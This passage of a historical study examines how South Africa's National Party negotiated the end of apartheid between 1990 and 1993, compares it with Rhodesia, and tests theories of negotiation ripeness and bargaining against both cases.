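If de Klerk had no choice, his decision is weak evidence about the benefits of acting early. The table lists judgements of how long white rule could have lasted. Giliomee reports those of the CIA, de Klerk and Derek Keys, a mining executive who became the National Party's last finance minister. Mostert reports the two from South African intelligence.

| Who | When | Judgement |
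|---|---|---|
| CIA | January 1989 | The security services could prolong white rule until deep into the next century |
| South African intelligence services | 1989 | Instability could turn into "a major crisis on a short timescale" |
| Du Preez | 1994 | The party could have stayed in power for years with the army's backing |
| De Klerk | 2002 | He could have stayed in power for at least ten more years |
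| Keys | 2010 | Finances did not force the government to negotiate, but conditions were tightening |
| Head of research, National Intelligence Service | In hindsight | The economy was on the brink of collapse |

Several of these witnesses had reason to defend their past choices. The National Intelligence Service had favoured negotiation, so its former officials had reason to say that nothing else would have worked. De Klerk made his estimate on television while explaining that staying in power would have been "devoid of morality", and he deserved more credit for leaving if he could have stayed for longer. He did not invent this motive later, since he told Giliomee two months after the speech that clinging to power would be immoral. Hamill nevertheless sees him as a practical politician who had concluded that apartheid led nowhere.

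The financial evidence is mixed. Keys was not in government in 1990, but Barend du Plessis was finance minister at the time and, according to Giliomee, made the same assessment in the mid-1990s. Du Plessis later gave Mostert a much darker picture, saying the choice was to "persist and collapse" or to plan at once and survive. He mentioned that foreign creditors had seized a shipment of the Reserve Bank's gold in Switzerland. South Africa was not bankrupt, but it had so little foreign credit that even a small setback of this kind could do real damage.

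Mostert concedes that South Africa could probably have lasted longer under purely peaceful pressure, even total boycotts. He worried more about the chance of an uprising that exhausted police could not contain. The CIA was more confident that the security forces would cope, but it made its assessment before the protests of 1989. Neither Mostert nor the CIA could know whether or when such an uprising would come.

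De Klerk could very likely have held on to power for some years. He would have had to keep the state of emergency in force, accept slow growth and risk a new revolt, and he had no good reason to expect better terms later. His position was still much stronger than Smith's in September 1976, when South Africa was pressing Smith to settle.

It also gave him some freedom over what to negotiate. Chris Heunis, Botha's constitutional affairs minister, later said that sanctions had made talks necessary but that "there was no need to negotiate only about the hand-over of power". De Klerk did not think he was negotiating only about that. In the months after the speech, he told Renwick that he would never turn back, but that he wanted some form of power-sharing and was not about to commit suicide.

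## South Africa, 1990 to 1993: what the government asked for and what it got

De Klerk entered the talks hoping for a power-sharing settlement, and at first the National Party wanted the constitution to protect groups as well as individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Panel Proposes Black Vote, White Rights* reported that an advisory council the party controlled proposed a two-chamber parliament in October 1990. Voters would elect the first chamber by proportional representation, and the second would represent races or regions.

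The government also refused to let an elected assembly write the constitution. De Klerk argued that this would cause a "constitutional vacuum", according to the contemporary report *government opposes constituent assembly*. He also had a more practical reason to object, because the ANC expected to win any election and an elected assembly would let it decide how much power the minority kept.

The government's chief negotiator, Gerrit Viljoen, said in 1991 that giving all political power to "the arithmetic majority" was "unacceptable and unworkable". South African History Online also quotes him as saying that the National Party would keep governing until the constitution changed.

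### The plan of September 1991

De Klerk set out his terms on 4 September 1991 in the National Party's *Constitutional Rule in a Participatory Democracy* (1991). Every adult would have a vote, but the plan limited what a majority could do:

- In place of a president, a college of three to five members from the largest parties would head the state. It would decide by consensus, so any member could block a decision, and the chair would rotate.
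- The college would appoint a multi-party cabinet, also by consensus.
- An upper house would represent nine regions. Every party that won more than a minimum share of a region's vote would get the same number of seats there. The lower house would need the upper house's consent to change the constitution or to pass laws affecting minorities or regions.
- Property owners would have an extra vote in local elections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africa's Parties Line Up on New Constitution*.

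The Los Angeles Times' *The Opening Volley in a Difficult Negotiation* gives an example of how the upper house would work. If the ANC won 70 per cent of the vote in the region around Johannesburg, the National Party 20 per cent and the Conservative Party 10 per cent, each party would get a third of the region's ten seats. The two mainly white parties would therefore hold two-thirds of the seats with 30 per cent of the vote.

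Mandela called the proposals "a recipe for continued conflict", as The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's Ruling Party Draws Fire* reported. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, the Inkatha leader and de Klerk's most likely black ally, also objected to the upper house.

Like the National Party's plan, the ANC's, published in April 1991, called for proportional representation, two houses of parliament, a bill of rights and courts that could strike down laws. But the ANC's senate could only delay laws, while the National Party's upper house could stop them. During the transition, the ANC wanted an interim government with full control of the state, including the security forces. The National Party offered other parties a voice in decisions while it stayed in charge.

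De Klerk's 1991 plan looks more like an opening bid than a minimum, though it is unclear how firmly he meant to hold to it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that his party's covering letter called it "by no means a final constitution" and that most analysts expected him to give up the collective presidency. Green Left's *De Klerk's plan to entrench white privilege* reports that he called the proposals the party's "bottom line" while campaigning in the white referendum of March 1992, but he had good reason to say that to white voters. The next month he was revising the proposals and wanted voters to elect the members of the executive council directly, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

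### How leverage moved once talks began

Legalising the ANC had moved the contest from force to votes, and the ANC could now recruit, march and strike openly. De Klerk also had conflicting roles, because as president he had to keep order during the talks and treat his opponents impartially, while as party leader he was competing with them.

The conflict between Inkatha and the ANC damaged de Klerk in July 1991, when documents showed that his government had secretly funded Inkatha and that Inkatha members had received arms and training for attacks on the ANC. A government commission had already found evidence of death squads in the security services, according to Country Studies' *The Quest for Peace*. De Klerk moved the defence minister to forestry and the police minister to prisons. He also said he was open to transitional arrangements that would prevent the government from misusing its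 power. The ANC's executive judged that his government was at its weakest and decided to press for an interim government.

More than 10,000 people died in political violence during the negotiations, mostly in fighting between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha. Kaufman (2012), in *The End of Apartheid*, argues that the ANC fought its black rivals while blaming de Klerk for the violence, and that this weakened his position and forced him to accept terms closer to the ANC's minimum than to his own. Giliomee, citing research based on court records, argues that the ANC and Inkatha, rather than the security forces, caused most of the deaths. If Giliomee is right, de Klerk was blamed for many killings his forces did not commit. But the Inkatha scandal had made the ANC's accusations believable, and the violence also showed that de Klerk could not keep order.

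Multi-party talks began in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA) and reached deadlock the following May. On 17 June 1992 attackers killed more than forty residents of Boipatong, a township south of Johannesburg. The ANC accused the government of complicity and broke off all talks. According to South African History Online's *Negotiating an end to the deadlock*, de Klerk tried to bring the ANC back by dropping his demands for extra upper-house seats for minority parties and for a 75 per cent majority to change the structure of the regions. Mandela still refused to meet him, so de Klerk had weakened his own proposals without getting anything in return.

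In August 1992 several hundred thousand people joined protests, and more than 90 per cent of the workforce took part in a general strike. According to Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990*, some in the ANC and the Communist Party wanted to copy the Leipzig crowds who had helped bring down East Germany's government in 1989. On 7 September soldiers of the Ciskei homeland shot and killed ANC marchers at Bisho. The new finance minister, Derek Keys, was warning that the economy was in serious trouble, and the country needed a settlement to win back investors. These pressures made delay increasingly damaging to the government.

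De Klerk could have declared another state of emergency, but he would have lost much of what he had gained since 1990. Country Studies records that by 1991 the government had met the conditions in the American sanctions Act of 1986, and several countries were lifting their sanctions. A crackdown would have put that relief at risk. It would also have returned him to P. W. Botha's position in 1986, but with a larger and better organised ANC against him. In January 1993 he told Parliament that if negotiations failed, "a devastating war will ensue" (Carlin 1993, *De Klerk warns of civil war if talks fail*).

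General Constand Viljoen, a former chief of the Defence Force, planned to disrupt the 1994 election, remove de Klerk and restart the negotiations. He told General George Meiring, who then held that post, that they and their men could take the country in an afternoon. Meiring agreed, but asked what they would do "the morning after the coup". He told Giliomee about the exchange in 2002. A coup could still have put white soldiers in control of the government, but it could not have changed the size of the black majority or ended the pressure from abroad.

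### The Record of Understanding

From August 1992 Roelf Meyer, the constitutional affairs minister, and Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's secretary-general, worked out terms for resuming talks, which De Klerk and Mandela approved on 26 September. The *Record of Understanding* (South African Government and ANC, 1992) provided for an elected, single-chamber assembly that would write the constitution within a fixed time and serve as an interim parliament. Only constitutional principles agreed in advance would bind it. De Klerk had accepted the elected assembly that he rejected in 1990.

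He got some protection in return. Existing law would stay in force until an interim constitution replaced it, which met his objection about a constitutional vacuum. A government of national unity would hold office during the transition. The parties would also settle the constitutional principles before the election, while the National Party still governed and its bargaining power did not depend on its share of the vote.

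The government also promised the ANC that it would release more political prisoners, ban the carrying of dangerous weapons in public, and fence and police workers' hostels linked to violence. Many of the hostels housed Inkatha supporters, and Buthelezi was furious. On 6 October he formed an alliance against the agreement with homeland leaders and white right-wing parties. De Klerk had lost the most important of the black allies he needed to offset the ANC's numbers.

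Mandela had nearly stopped the agreement two days before the summit. Three men convicted of murder were still in prison, and the government said it needed new legislation before it could free them. The other ANC leaders were willing to wait. Mandela telephoned de Klerk and said there would be no summit unless he released the men. De Klerk called back twenty minutes later and agreed, although the issue was highly sensitive among whites. South African History Online reports that the ultimatum worried some of Mandela's senior colleagues as much as it worried de Klerk. Mandela seems to have judged better than they did how badly de Klerk needed an agreement.

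### Slovo's offer

The government still controlled the army, the police and the civil service. Joe Slovo, the chairman of the Communist Party and a former chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, thought this control would outlast an election defeat. He told the Independent in October 1992 that even if the ANC won 70 per cent of the vote, the civil service would be "exactly the same the day after as the day before", and so would the army, police and courts. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out that the ANC had no civil service of its own ready to take over.

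Slovo therefore proposed compromises, which he explained to Carlin (1992), in *ANC radical softens his line*:

- For perhaps three to five years after the adoption of a new constitution, the majority party would have to share the cabinet with minority parties in proportion to their votes.
- Civil servants, soldiers and police would have guarantees about their jobs and pensions.
- There would be an amnesty.

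The first of these became known as the "sunset clause" because it would expire. Slovo said his motives were "purely selfish". He argued that most officials cared more about their pensions than about politics, and that they would be less likely to help anyone trying to sabotage the new government if they felt safe. White farmers in Rhodesia had similar leverage.

He accepted that minority parties, including the National Party, would sit in the cabinet, but insisted that they must not be able to paralyse it and that power-sharing could not be permanent.

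Some in the ANC thought even this was too much. In *Winning democracy in South Africa*, Dixon (1992) reports that Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's leadership, said it would be "building its own funeral pyre" if it left the old army, police and officials in place. Slovo believed that the balance of forces favoured the ANC, but answered that there was no guarantee it would be more favourable in two years' time (Dixon 1992). Meanwhile the economy was getting worse for the ANC's own supporters.

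The leadership adopted a more cautious version in November. The ANC's *Negotiations* (1992) considers three options: returning to armed struggle, dragging out the talks until the government surrendered, or settling quickly. It recommends settling quickly, partly because the government could use a delay to entrench itself. It accepts that a coalition might be necessary even after the final constitution, and that job security, redundancy payments and a general amnesty might have to be part of the deal.

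The time limit also eased the commitment problem. An ANC government would need white officials and officers most in its first few years, so it would have its own reasons to keep a promise that lasted only that long. A permanent veto would have depended on the ANC honouring it long after the party had stopped needing their help.

In early 1993 the government and the ANC agreed on a five-year coalition. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that de Klerk had given up his demand for ten years of power-sharing with a white veto. The ANC also agreed to negotiate over giving the regions more power, according to The Independent's *Mandela agrees to postponement of majority rule*.

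### The interim constitution of November 1993

The last major dispute was about how the coalition cabinet would make decisions. The government wanted to require a two-thirds majority, while the ANC wanted a simple majority (Carlin 1993, *SA set for dawn of democracy*). Most people expected the ANC to win more than half the vote but less than two-thirds. Under the government's rule, it would have needed another party's support for every decision.

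Mandela and de Klerk met on 16 November to settle the remaining questions, and de Klerk gave up the two-thirds rule. Under the new text, the cabinet had only to consider the "consensus-seeking spirit" behind a government of national unity (Los Angeles Times, *New S. African Charter Endorses Rights for All*). The ANC agreed to let provinces write their own constitutions immediately after the election instead of waiting two years. The multi-party conference approved the interim constitution early on 18 November.

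| What the National Party had wanted | What happened to the demand |
|---|---|
| No elected constituent assembly | Conceded in September 1992, though principles agreed beforehand would bind the assembly |
| A collective presidency with a rotating chair | Replaced by one president, with a deputy president for each party holding at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly |
| An upper house with equal seats for large and small parties | Replaced by a senate in which each provincial legislature chose ten members |
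| Ten years of power-sharing with a minority veto | Reduced to five years without a veto, with cabinet posts for parties holding at least 20 seats |
| Strong regional governments | Partly met, with nine provinces that had their own legislatures |
| A bill of rights enforced by the courts | Met, and the ANC had wanted one too |
| Control of the state until the constitution changed | Largely met, though a multi-party council began to oversee the government in December 1993 |

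The National Party also got some influence over the final constitution. The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act 200 of 1993* (1993) gave the elected assembly two years to pass the final text by a two-thirds majority. If the assembly failed, a panel of experts would try to find a compromise. If that failed, a simple majority of the assembly could put a draft to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent of the vote. If it fell short, a newly elected assembly could pass a text by a 60 per cent majority.

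Parties with just over a third of the assembly could therefore delay the constitution, but they needed the support of more than 40 per cent of voters or members to keep blocking it. The Constitutional Court also had to certify that the final text complied with the agreed principles, and no majority could remove that requirement. This was a stronger safeguard than the coalition, which would end after five years.

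After the April 1994 election, the National Party received six cabinet posts and de Klerk became one of Mandela's two deputy presidents, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Powersharing Transitional Government*.

### Whether de Klerk bargained badly

Giliomee argues that de Klerk gave up a strong bargaining position. In his view, the government still had loyal security forces and enough money to hold out for power-sharing, but it abandoned most of its demands in September 1992 in the hope of a stable coalition with the ANC. Six months earlier, it had told white voters that a "yes" in the referendum meant rejecting majority rule. Giliomee thinks the safeguards it won instead were weak, because the constitutional principles were vague and, he says, the parliamentary majority had the final say over who sat on the body that recommended judges.

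Niel Barnard, the former intelligence chief, blames de Klerk's methods. He told Giliomee that de Klerk ignored the advice of his security and intelligence chiefs because he thought he had enough political skill to handle everything himself. Barnard also believes that P. W. Botha could have persuaded Mandela to govern jointly for ten years.

Some of Mandela's remarks support Barnard. Shortly after his release, Mandela said he was flexible on all the fundamental issues, including minority rights, though in private talks before his release he had insisted on majority rule and rejected group rights. He later told Giliomee that having to negotiate with de Klerk instead of Botha was one of the greatest disappointments of his life. But Giliomee accepts that this was partly because Mandela and de Klerk were competing for votes and attention abroad, as Mandela and Botha never did.

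De Klerk asked for ten years of power-sharing, and the ANC refused. Botha might have had more leverage if he had asked earlier, while the ANC was still illegal and Mandela was in prison. But Mandela would then have had to persuade the rest of the ANC to accept the deal, and many of its members found even Slovo's much smaller concession hard to accept.

De Klerk maintained that the agreements had met his main objectives. In his January 1993 speech he said that other parties were coming to accept his view that winner-takes-all majority rule could not work, that South Africa needed a free market and that regions should have real powers. He was partly right, since the ANC had accepted a coalition and dropped its demand for nationalisation. But he was also reassuring white voters, many of whom thought he had surrendered. Hamill concludes that both the interim and the final constitutions fell well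 short of the 1991 proposals.

Whether de Klerk did well depends partly on which of his aims one counts. He got an orderly handover, a bill of rights and a place in government, but he failed to get the lasting minority veto that was the central purpose of the 1991 plan.

Colin Eglin, the chief negotiator of the liberal Democratic Party, thought the coalition agreed in early 1993 was "as good a deal as Mr de Klerk could have hoped for". As a rival, Eglin had no obvious reason to flatter de Klerk, but he was speaking nine months before de Klerk gave up the two-thirds rule in cabinet. The government's spokesman, David Steward, defended that concession by saying the settlement would break down if the ANC ignored the minority's views. Steward was predicting how the ANC would behave, and the text gave the National Party no way to enforce that behaviour.

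The ANC's internal debate is the best evidence that the government could never have obtained a permanent veto. Even Slovo, who was arguing for compromise, ruled one out. De Klerk could threaten to delay, but delay was hurting his government as well as the ANC, and he had no believable way to return to the old system.

Giliomee's criticism is stronger when applied to smaller gains. De Klerk made concessions after Boipatong without getting anything in return, and he accepted an elected assembly before the ANC had agreed to extend the coalition beyond the writing of the constitution. The ANC's strategy paper shows that the ANC feared both a long delay and sabotage by the army and civil service. De Klerk might have used those fears to win a longer coalition or a stronger say in cabinet, but the ANC would still have led the government.

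## Which pressures moved the decisions

De Klerk made concessions in 1992 and 1993 without facing an army that could beat his own, while Smith refused British terms in 1968 even though Rhodesia was under UN sanctions. Comparing the seven decisions helps to separate the pressures these governments could tolerate from those that changed their decisions.

The table rates five pressures at the time of each decision, and the ratings are rough judgements. A patron is a foreign government whose support a party needs to keep governing or fighting. War of any kind counts as military pressure, while riots, strikes and mass protest count as internal revolt.

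| Decision | Military pressure | Sanctions and lost credit | Pressure from a patron | Cold War setting | Internal revolt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, 1966–72 | Weak | Moderate | None | Little direct effect | Weak until the "no" campaign of 1972 | Refused in 1966 and 1968, accepted easier terms in 1971 |
| Rhodesia, 1976 | Growing | Moderate | Very strong, from South Africa | US alarm about Cubans in Angola | Weak | Conceded majority rule within two years |
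| Rhodesia, 1979 | Strong | Moderate to strong | Strong, from South Africa | Moscow wary of a wider war | Weak | Conceded new elections under a British governor |
| South Africa, 1985 | Weak at home | Strong, mainly from banks | None | Superpower rivalry, Cubans in Angola | Strong | Refused |
| Angola and Namibia, 1988 | Strong | Strong, on arms and credit | None | Superpowers cooperating | Contained by emergency rule | Conceded Namibian independence |
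| South Africa, 1990 | Weak | Strong | None | Soviet bloc collapsing | Moderate, reviving | Legalised the ANC and offered talks |
| South Africa, 1992–93 | Weak | Easing, but investors stayed away | None | Over | Strong | Conceded an elected assembly, then majority rule with a five-year coalition |

Both governments were under some form of sanctions when they made each decision, so sanctions alone cannot explain why they refused in one year and conceded in another. Smith turned down the *Fearless* terms five months after the UN banned nearly all trade with Rhodesia. He signed an agreement in 1971, when the sanctions had changed little but Britain was asking for much less.

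Internal revolt also doesn't consistently match the decisions. It was strong both when Botha refused in 1985 and when de Klerk conceded in 1992, and Rhodesia's government conceded twice without facing much of it. Military pressure matches the decisions better, since it was weak at the refusals and strong or growing at three of the five later concessions. But de Klerk made the other two without facing a serious military threat, so a government could concede for other reasons.

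Only the Rhodesian government came under pressure from a patron, and it conceded each time. Fear of Soviet and Cuban gains led Kissinger to press for majority rule in Rhodesia in 1976, but it also gave Botha a reason to refuse the ANC in 1985.

Seven decisions in two countries cannot establish which pressures drove them, especially because the earlier decisions influenced the later ones. De Klerk had studied Rhodesia's mistakes and seen the Namibian settlement work. Some pressures also build up over time, so a government may refuse to negotiate while it still has foreign currency and young conscripts, then give way to the same pressure years later when it is short of both.

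### Pressures that worked through others

The guerrillas in Rhodesia did most of their damage indirectly and never came close to capturing Salisbury. They made whites emigrate, which left Smith with fewer soldiers and taxpayers. They also made South Africa, his patron, afraid of a wider war, so it withdrew its support in 1976.

In South Africa, the township revolt did much of its economic damage by alarming foreign bankers. Historians who ask whether revolt or finance pushed the government to negotiate are therefore partly counting the same pressure twice.

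Economists and campaigners disagree about how much sanctions achieved. Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concludes that they probably played a very small part in ending apartheid, citing their limited economic impact and the long delay before political change. He thinks their main effect was psychological and offers the collapse of the communist bloc as an alternative explanation for apartheid's end. Mandela, by contrast, told *Time* magazine in 1993 that sanctions had without doubt helped to end apartheid, according to WHYY's *Mandela’s South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. A campaigner who had worked for sanctions since 1966 wrote on South African History Online that they were important but neither quick nor overwhelmingly effective.

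The delay is weaker evidence against sanctions than Levy suggests, because a country that loses foreign credit suffers gradually, through years of slow growth. His alternative explanation, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, also has a timing problem, since Botha's officials were meeting Mandela well before it happened. A psychological effect also need not be small. Kaufman argues that international isolation hit Afrikaners hard because they thought of themselves as part of the white West.

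The effects of sanctions and the end of the Cold War may also have depended on each other. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, describes research that found whites were willing to bear the cost of sanctions because they feared a Soviet-backed ANC government.

Suppose a white voter rates life under continued white rule at 60 and life under an ANC government allied to Moscow at 30. If sanctions lower the first rating to 45, the voter still prefers white rule. If Moscow then withdraws and the second rating rises to 50, the voter prefers a settlement, even though sanctions have not tightened. Either change alone would have left the voter opposed, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

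### Rhodesia's neighbour and South Africa's creditors

From March 1976 Rhodesia depended on South Africa for almost all its overseas trade, so Vorster could ask for a specific concession and make refusing it unbearable within weeks. Smith announced majority rule five days after the meeting in Pretoria.

No country had such a hold over South Africa, which had its own ports and had prepared for trade sanctions. The foreign banks came closest, but they mainly wanted their money back, and in 1986 they would not say exactly which reforms they required. Once they had stopped lending, they had less left to threaten it with. Britain and the United States could stop protecting South Africa from further sanctions, but these would have taken time to do damage. More than eight years passed between Chase Manhattan's decision to stop renewing loans and the interim constitution.

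A patron's pressure could also disappear quickly. Vorster stopped pressing Smith in January 1977, once his own interests had changed. The guerrillas also had patrons. In 1979, Mozambique and Zambia pushed the Patriotic Front towards a settlement just as South Africa was refusing to pay for the Rhodesian government to fight a bigger war.

The ANC had a similar weakness. *Getting to CODESA* (Jolobe 2014), a study of why the South African talks began, reports that after the ANC lost its camps in Angola under the New York Accords, its fighters moved to Zambia and then to East Africa, too far away to fight in any meaningful way. In January 1990 Alfred Nzo, the ANC's secretary-general, mistakenly read out a confidential document at a press conference. The document admitted that the ANC could no longer step up the armed struggle.

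### Zartman's theory of ripeness

The political scientist I. William Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that enemies often leave workable proposals lying around for years. They take them up only when they can no longer get what they want by themselves and the attempt has become painful. He calls such a moment ripe. His theory has three main elements:

- **A mutually hurting stalemate.** Both sides believe that they cannot win by escalating and that carrying on will hurt them. They need not suffer equally or for the same reasons.
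- **A way out.** Both sides believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. They need not know what it will be.
- **Leaders able to deliver.** Each side has recognised leaders who can speak for it and make their followers keep an agreement.

Zartman first included such leaders in his definition of ripeness. He later removed them because they concern how each side is organised rather than what it believes, but he still thinks productive talks need them.

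A ripe moment does not guarantee talks or an agreement. Somebody has to seize the moment for talks to begin, and Zartman thinks the parties must also develop a settlement that attracts them for its own sake, or they will go back to fighting when their prospects improve. He gives the 1984 agreement between South Africa and Angola, which soon failed, as an example of a truce without such a settlement.

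The Angolan settlement of 1988 fits the theory best. Crocker wrote in his memoirs that the situation "ripened" in the second half of 1987, and that the clashes of June 1988 confirmed a precarious military stalemate. The failures also fit. At Geneva in 1976 the guerrillas expected to win without a deal, so there was no mutual stalemate. After Smith's internal settlement of 1978, Muzorewa could not deliver a ceasefire. In 1985 Botha's government was under severe pressure but saw no acceptable way out.

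Zartman admits that pain can also harden resistance, especially among people who believe their cause is just and treat pressure as proof of it. Botha's warning to foreign critics in the Rubicon speech sounds like this reaction. But he announced several reforms within weeks, so the pressure did not simply make him more stubborn.

### Stedman's test on Zimbabwe

Stephen Stedman, in *Peacemaking in Civil War*, compares four attempts to mediate in Rhodesia: Vorster and Kaunda's in 1974–75, Kissinger's in 1976, the British and American initiative that began in 1977, and the Lancaster House conference. The first three failed. As Zartman and Jolobe summarise his conclusions, Stedman kept the idea of ripeness but changed it in several ways:

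- Neither side is a single actor. Factions argue over whether they are in a stalemate, and a leader may fear rivals at home more than the enemy.
- The parties need not all see a stalemate, or see it at the same time. Their patrons may see it for them.
- The military wings on both sides must support negotiation.
- Both sides may agree to settle because each thinks the settlement will bring it victory.

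The evidence from 1979 supports most of this. The guerrillas thought time was on their side, but the governments that hosted them wanted the war to end. Mugabe's military commander, Tongogara, delivered Mozambique's warning against walking out of the talks. Both Muzorewa and the Patriotic Front expected to do well in the election.

Stedman also judged that Smith had to lose the leadership before a settlement was possible, according to *Leadership Change and Negotiation Initiatives in Intractable Civil Conflicts* (Lieberfeld, 2016). Smith's lone vote against the constitution in October 1979 suggests that he would have been a serious obstacle as prime minister. But he had accepted majority rule in 1976, when Vorster left him no good alternative. With enough South African pressure, he might have signed in 1979 as well.

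These changes make the theory more accurate but less precise. If only some of the parties need to see a stalemate, and their patrons can see it for them, a researcher can find signs of ripeness in almost any long war.

### Lieberfeld's test on South Africa

Daniel Lieberfeld first compared South Africa's move to negotiation with Israel's talks with the Palestinians. Jolobe lists the five changes that Lieberfeld found in both conflicts, each of them necessary but none sufficient:

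- Each side concluded that it could not force the other to give up its national goals.
- Each side decided that things could not go on as they were.
- Each side saw better prospects for negotiation.
- Pragmatists with a concern for security took over the government.
- The government found nobody else to negotiate with in place of its main opponent.

Rhodesia's whites were slow to accept that they had to settle with the Patriotic Front. Smith tried to settle with Muzorewa instead in 1978, and only the continuing war showed that this would not work. Botha likewise spent years looking for black leaders who would work within his institutions. Jolobe argues that the National Party turned to the ANC because it wanted black South Africans to accept its constitutional reforms, and only the ANC could get them to do so. In his view, the government saw negotiation as the next stage of reform rather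 than as an admission that reform had failed.

In his 2016 article, Lieberfeld added the cases of Mozambique, Northern Ireland and the Indonesian province of Aceh. He found that governments tended to open talks when they had recently regained control but expected to weaken later, whereas in Zartman's account the stronger side is already weakening. Lieberfeld's finding fits South Africa, where, by Kaufman's account, emergency rule halved the death rate from political violence between 1986 and 1987. De Klerk could tell white voters that he was not giving in to force.

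Rhodesia does not fit this pattern. In 1976 Smith conceded while his position was getting visibly worse, and he was the same leader who had refused before. Lieberfeld also found that rebels were usually ready to talk first and that a change in the government's position then made talks possible. The ANC was ready before de Klerk was. But the Rhodesian guerrillas were the more reluctant side at Geneva in 1976 and over the constitution in October 1979.

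Another limit is that Lieberfeld studied only five conflicts, all of which ended in agreement. In each, a new government leader had taken over before the breakthrough. He also searched two databases of civil wars and found no case in which a government dropped a long-standing refusal to recognise rebels without a change of leader. This is useful evidence, but it does not show how often new leaders keep refusing, as Botha did after 1978.

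He argues that de Klerk overestimated how many votes his party and its allies could win, and that National Party leaders would probably not have begun talks if they had foreseen how much power they would lose. Muzorewa's delegation made a similar mistake in 1979. In both countries a government agreed to a vote partly because it misjudged the voters, and a theory based on pain and stalemate does not account for this.

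### Mutual weakness

Adam and Moodley (1993), in *The Opening of the Apartheid Mind*, attribute the South African talks to the two sides' "mutual weakness, rather than their equal strength". They compare the two sides to partners in a forced marriage, who accept it because every alternative is worse. The ANC had wide symbolic support but little military capacity or economic leverage, and few people who could run a state. The National Party had the army, the civil service and the support of business, but faced a future under siege.

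The ANC and the South African government were weak in different ways, so calling them evenly matched is less accurate. The ANC could not overthrow the government, as Nzo had accidentally admitted, and the government could not get most South Africans to accept its rule. Each had something the other lacked, since the ANC could give a new constitution legitimacy and the National Party's supporters could keep the administration and the economy running.

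Adam and Moodley also warn against "false colonial analogies", a warning that applies to comparisons with Rhodesia. They expected white South Africans to remain a major force in the economy, the army and the civil service even under President Mandela. Writing in January 1993, before the ANC had won an election, they may have overestimated how much power whites would keep. But a South African government that expected its supporters to keep so much after a settlement had less reason to fear one.

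### Whether ripeness is visible only afterwards

A common objection to ripeness theory is that nobody can identify a ripe moment until talks have begun. Jolobe quotes John Paul Lederach, a mediator with long experience in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, who says ripeness is easier to see in hindsight than in advance. He adds that people in the middle of a crisis rarely think their conflict is ready to settle. Other critics call the theory circular because its supporters judge whether a moment was ripe by whether talks started.

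Zartman replies that researchers can look for ripeness separately from its results. They can check casualties and costs, leaders' statements that they cannot win or cannot bear further escalation, and signs that each side thinks the other will make a deal. If they find this evidence but no talks follow, the moment was ripe and nobody seized it. He accepts that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come.

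Some records from the time support his reply. In August 1979 David Smith told South African officials that Rhodesia was not winning the war. In 1987, Jolobe reports, South Africa's constitutional development department argued in a secret paper that reform could not succeed within apartheid, and proposed ending the state of emergency and negotiating a new constitution. The ANC learned of these proposals, and that October its leaders privately resolved that both sides would have to negotiate any suspension of violence. These people expressed doubts about victory, or looked for a way out, before they knew that a settlement would follow.

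But the same records would not have helped anyone forecast the date. Jolobe places the ripe moment between January and August 1989, about two years after the secret paper. Forecasters at the time disagreed widely. Adam and Moodley say their 1986 book, *South Africa without Apartheid*, predicted the negotiations, but in January 1989 the CIA thought white rule could last deep into the next century. *Political Fragility and the Timing of Conflict Mediation* (2022) still finds "considerable confusion" over how to identify the right time for mediation.

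Zartman's theory is also hard to disprove, because he holds that a stalemate exists only if the parties believe they are in one. When a government refuses to negotiate despite heavy pressure, as Botha's did in 1985, he can say that its leaders had not yet recognised the stalemate, and he may well be right. The theory is more useful as a list of things to look for than as an explanation of why talks began in one year and not another.

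### Botha and de Klerk

If ripeness depends on what leaders believe, it matters who the leaders are. Lieberfeld argues that de Klerk responded to pressures that had failed to move Botha. The Soviet Union had begun to withdraw from southern Africa in the mid-1980s, while Botha was still warning of a communist onslaught. Botha insisted on political rights for racial groups, opposed de Klerk's 1992 referendum and rejected a unitary democracy until his death in 2006. Mike Louw, the second-in-command of the National Intelligence Service, thought Botha lacked the mental flexibility for a settlement. De Klerk, a lawyer, believed a constitution could balance minority and majority interests.

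Lieberfeld also stresses that someone else could easily have become leader. After Botha's stroke, de Klerk beat the finance minister, Barend du Plessis, by only eight votes in a party caucus of 130. Du Plessis was Botha's choice, and Lieberfeld thinks he might have let Botha finish his term as president and not pursued de Klerk's policy.

Adam and Moodley give individuals less credit, arguing that even charismatic leaders can be effective only when circumstances are ripe, and that stories about great men hide the limits within which they act. The two presidents faced different pressures. By February 1990 de Klerk had seen Namibia vote peacefully, mass protest revive and communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, none of which had happened when Botha refused in 1985. Botha had also authorised the secret talks with Mandela and accepted the agreement on Namibia, so he was capable of dealing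 with enemies.

The narrow caucus vote shows that de Klerk might have lost, but not that du Plessis would have refused to negotiate. Du Plessis knew the state of the country's finances better than anyone else in the cabinet, and he later described the choice as one between planning at once and collapse. Even de Klerk, in Hamill's view the most conservative of the candidates, decided to legalise the ANC, so one of the others would probably have opened talks before long, although perhaps later and in smaller steps. Botha's departure therefore probably did more to make negotiation possible than the choice of de Klerk to succeed him.

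## Whether negotiating early wins better terms

De Klerk concluded from Rhodesia that a ruling minority gets its best terms by negotiating while it still holds decisive power, and Toynbee's warning about a wasting asset implies the same. On this reasoning, a side that is getting weaker should settle as soon as it can, because it can expect less from later talks. But this assumes that the other side will accept an early deal and will still keep it after becoming the stronger side, and both assumptions are doubtful in Rhodesia and South Africa.

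### How two sides divide a gain

The standard model of bargaining comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Neither side will accept less than it would get without a deal, so each gets that amount first. The rest is the gain from agreeing. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If both sides value every unit equally, this means splitting the gain evenly. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that in 1982 Ariel Rubinstein justified the same even split differently.

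Suppose a country has 100 units of income and security to divide in each of two periods. In the first period, the minority runs the state and can get 60 units without a deal, while the majority can get 10. Repression, strikes and sanctions waste the other 30. If the two sides settle, they save those 30 units and split them equally, so the minority gets 75 and the majority gets 25.

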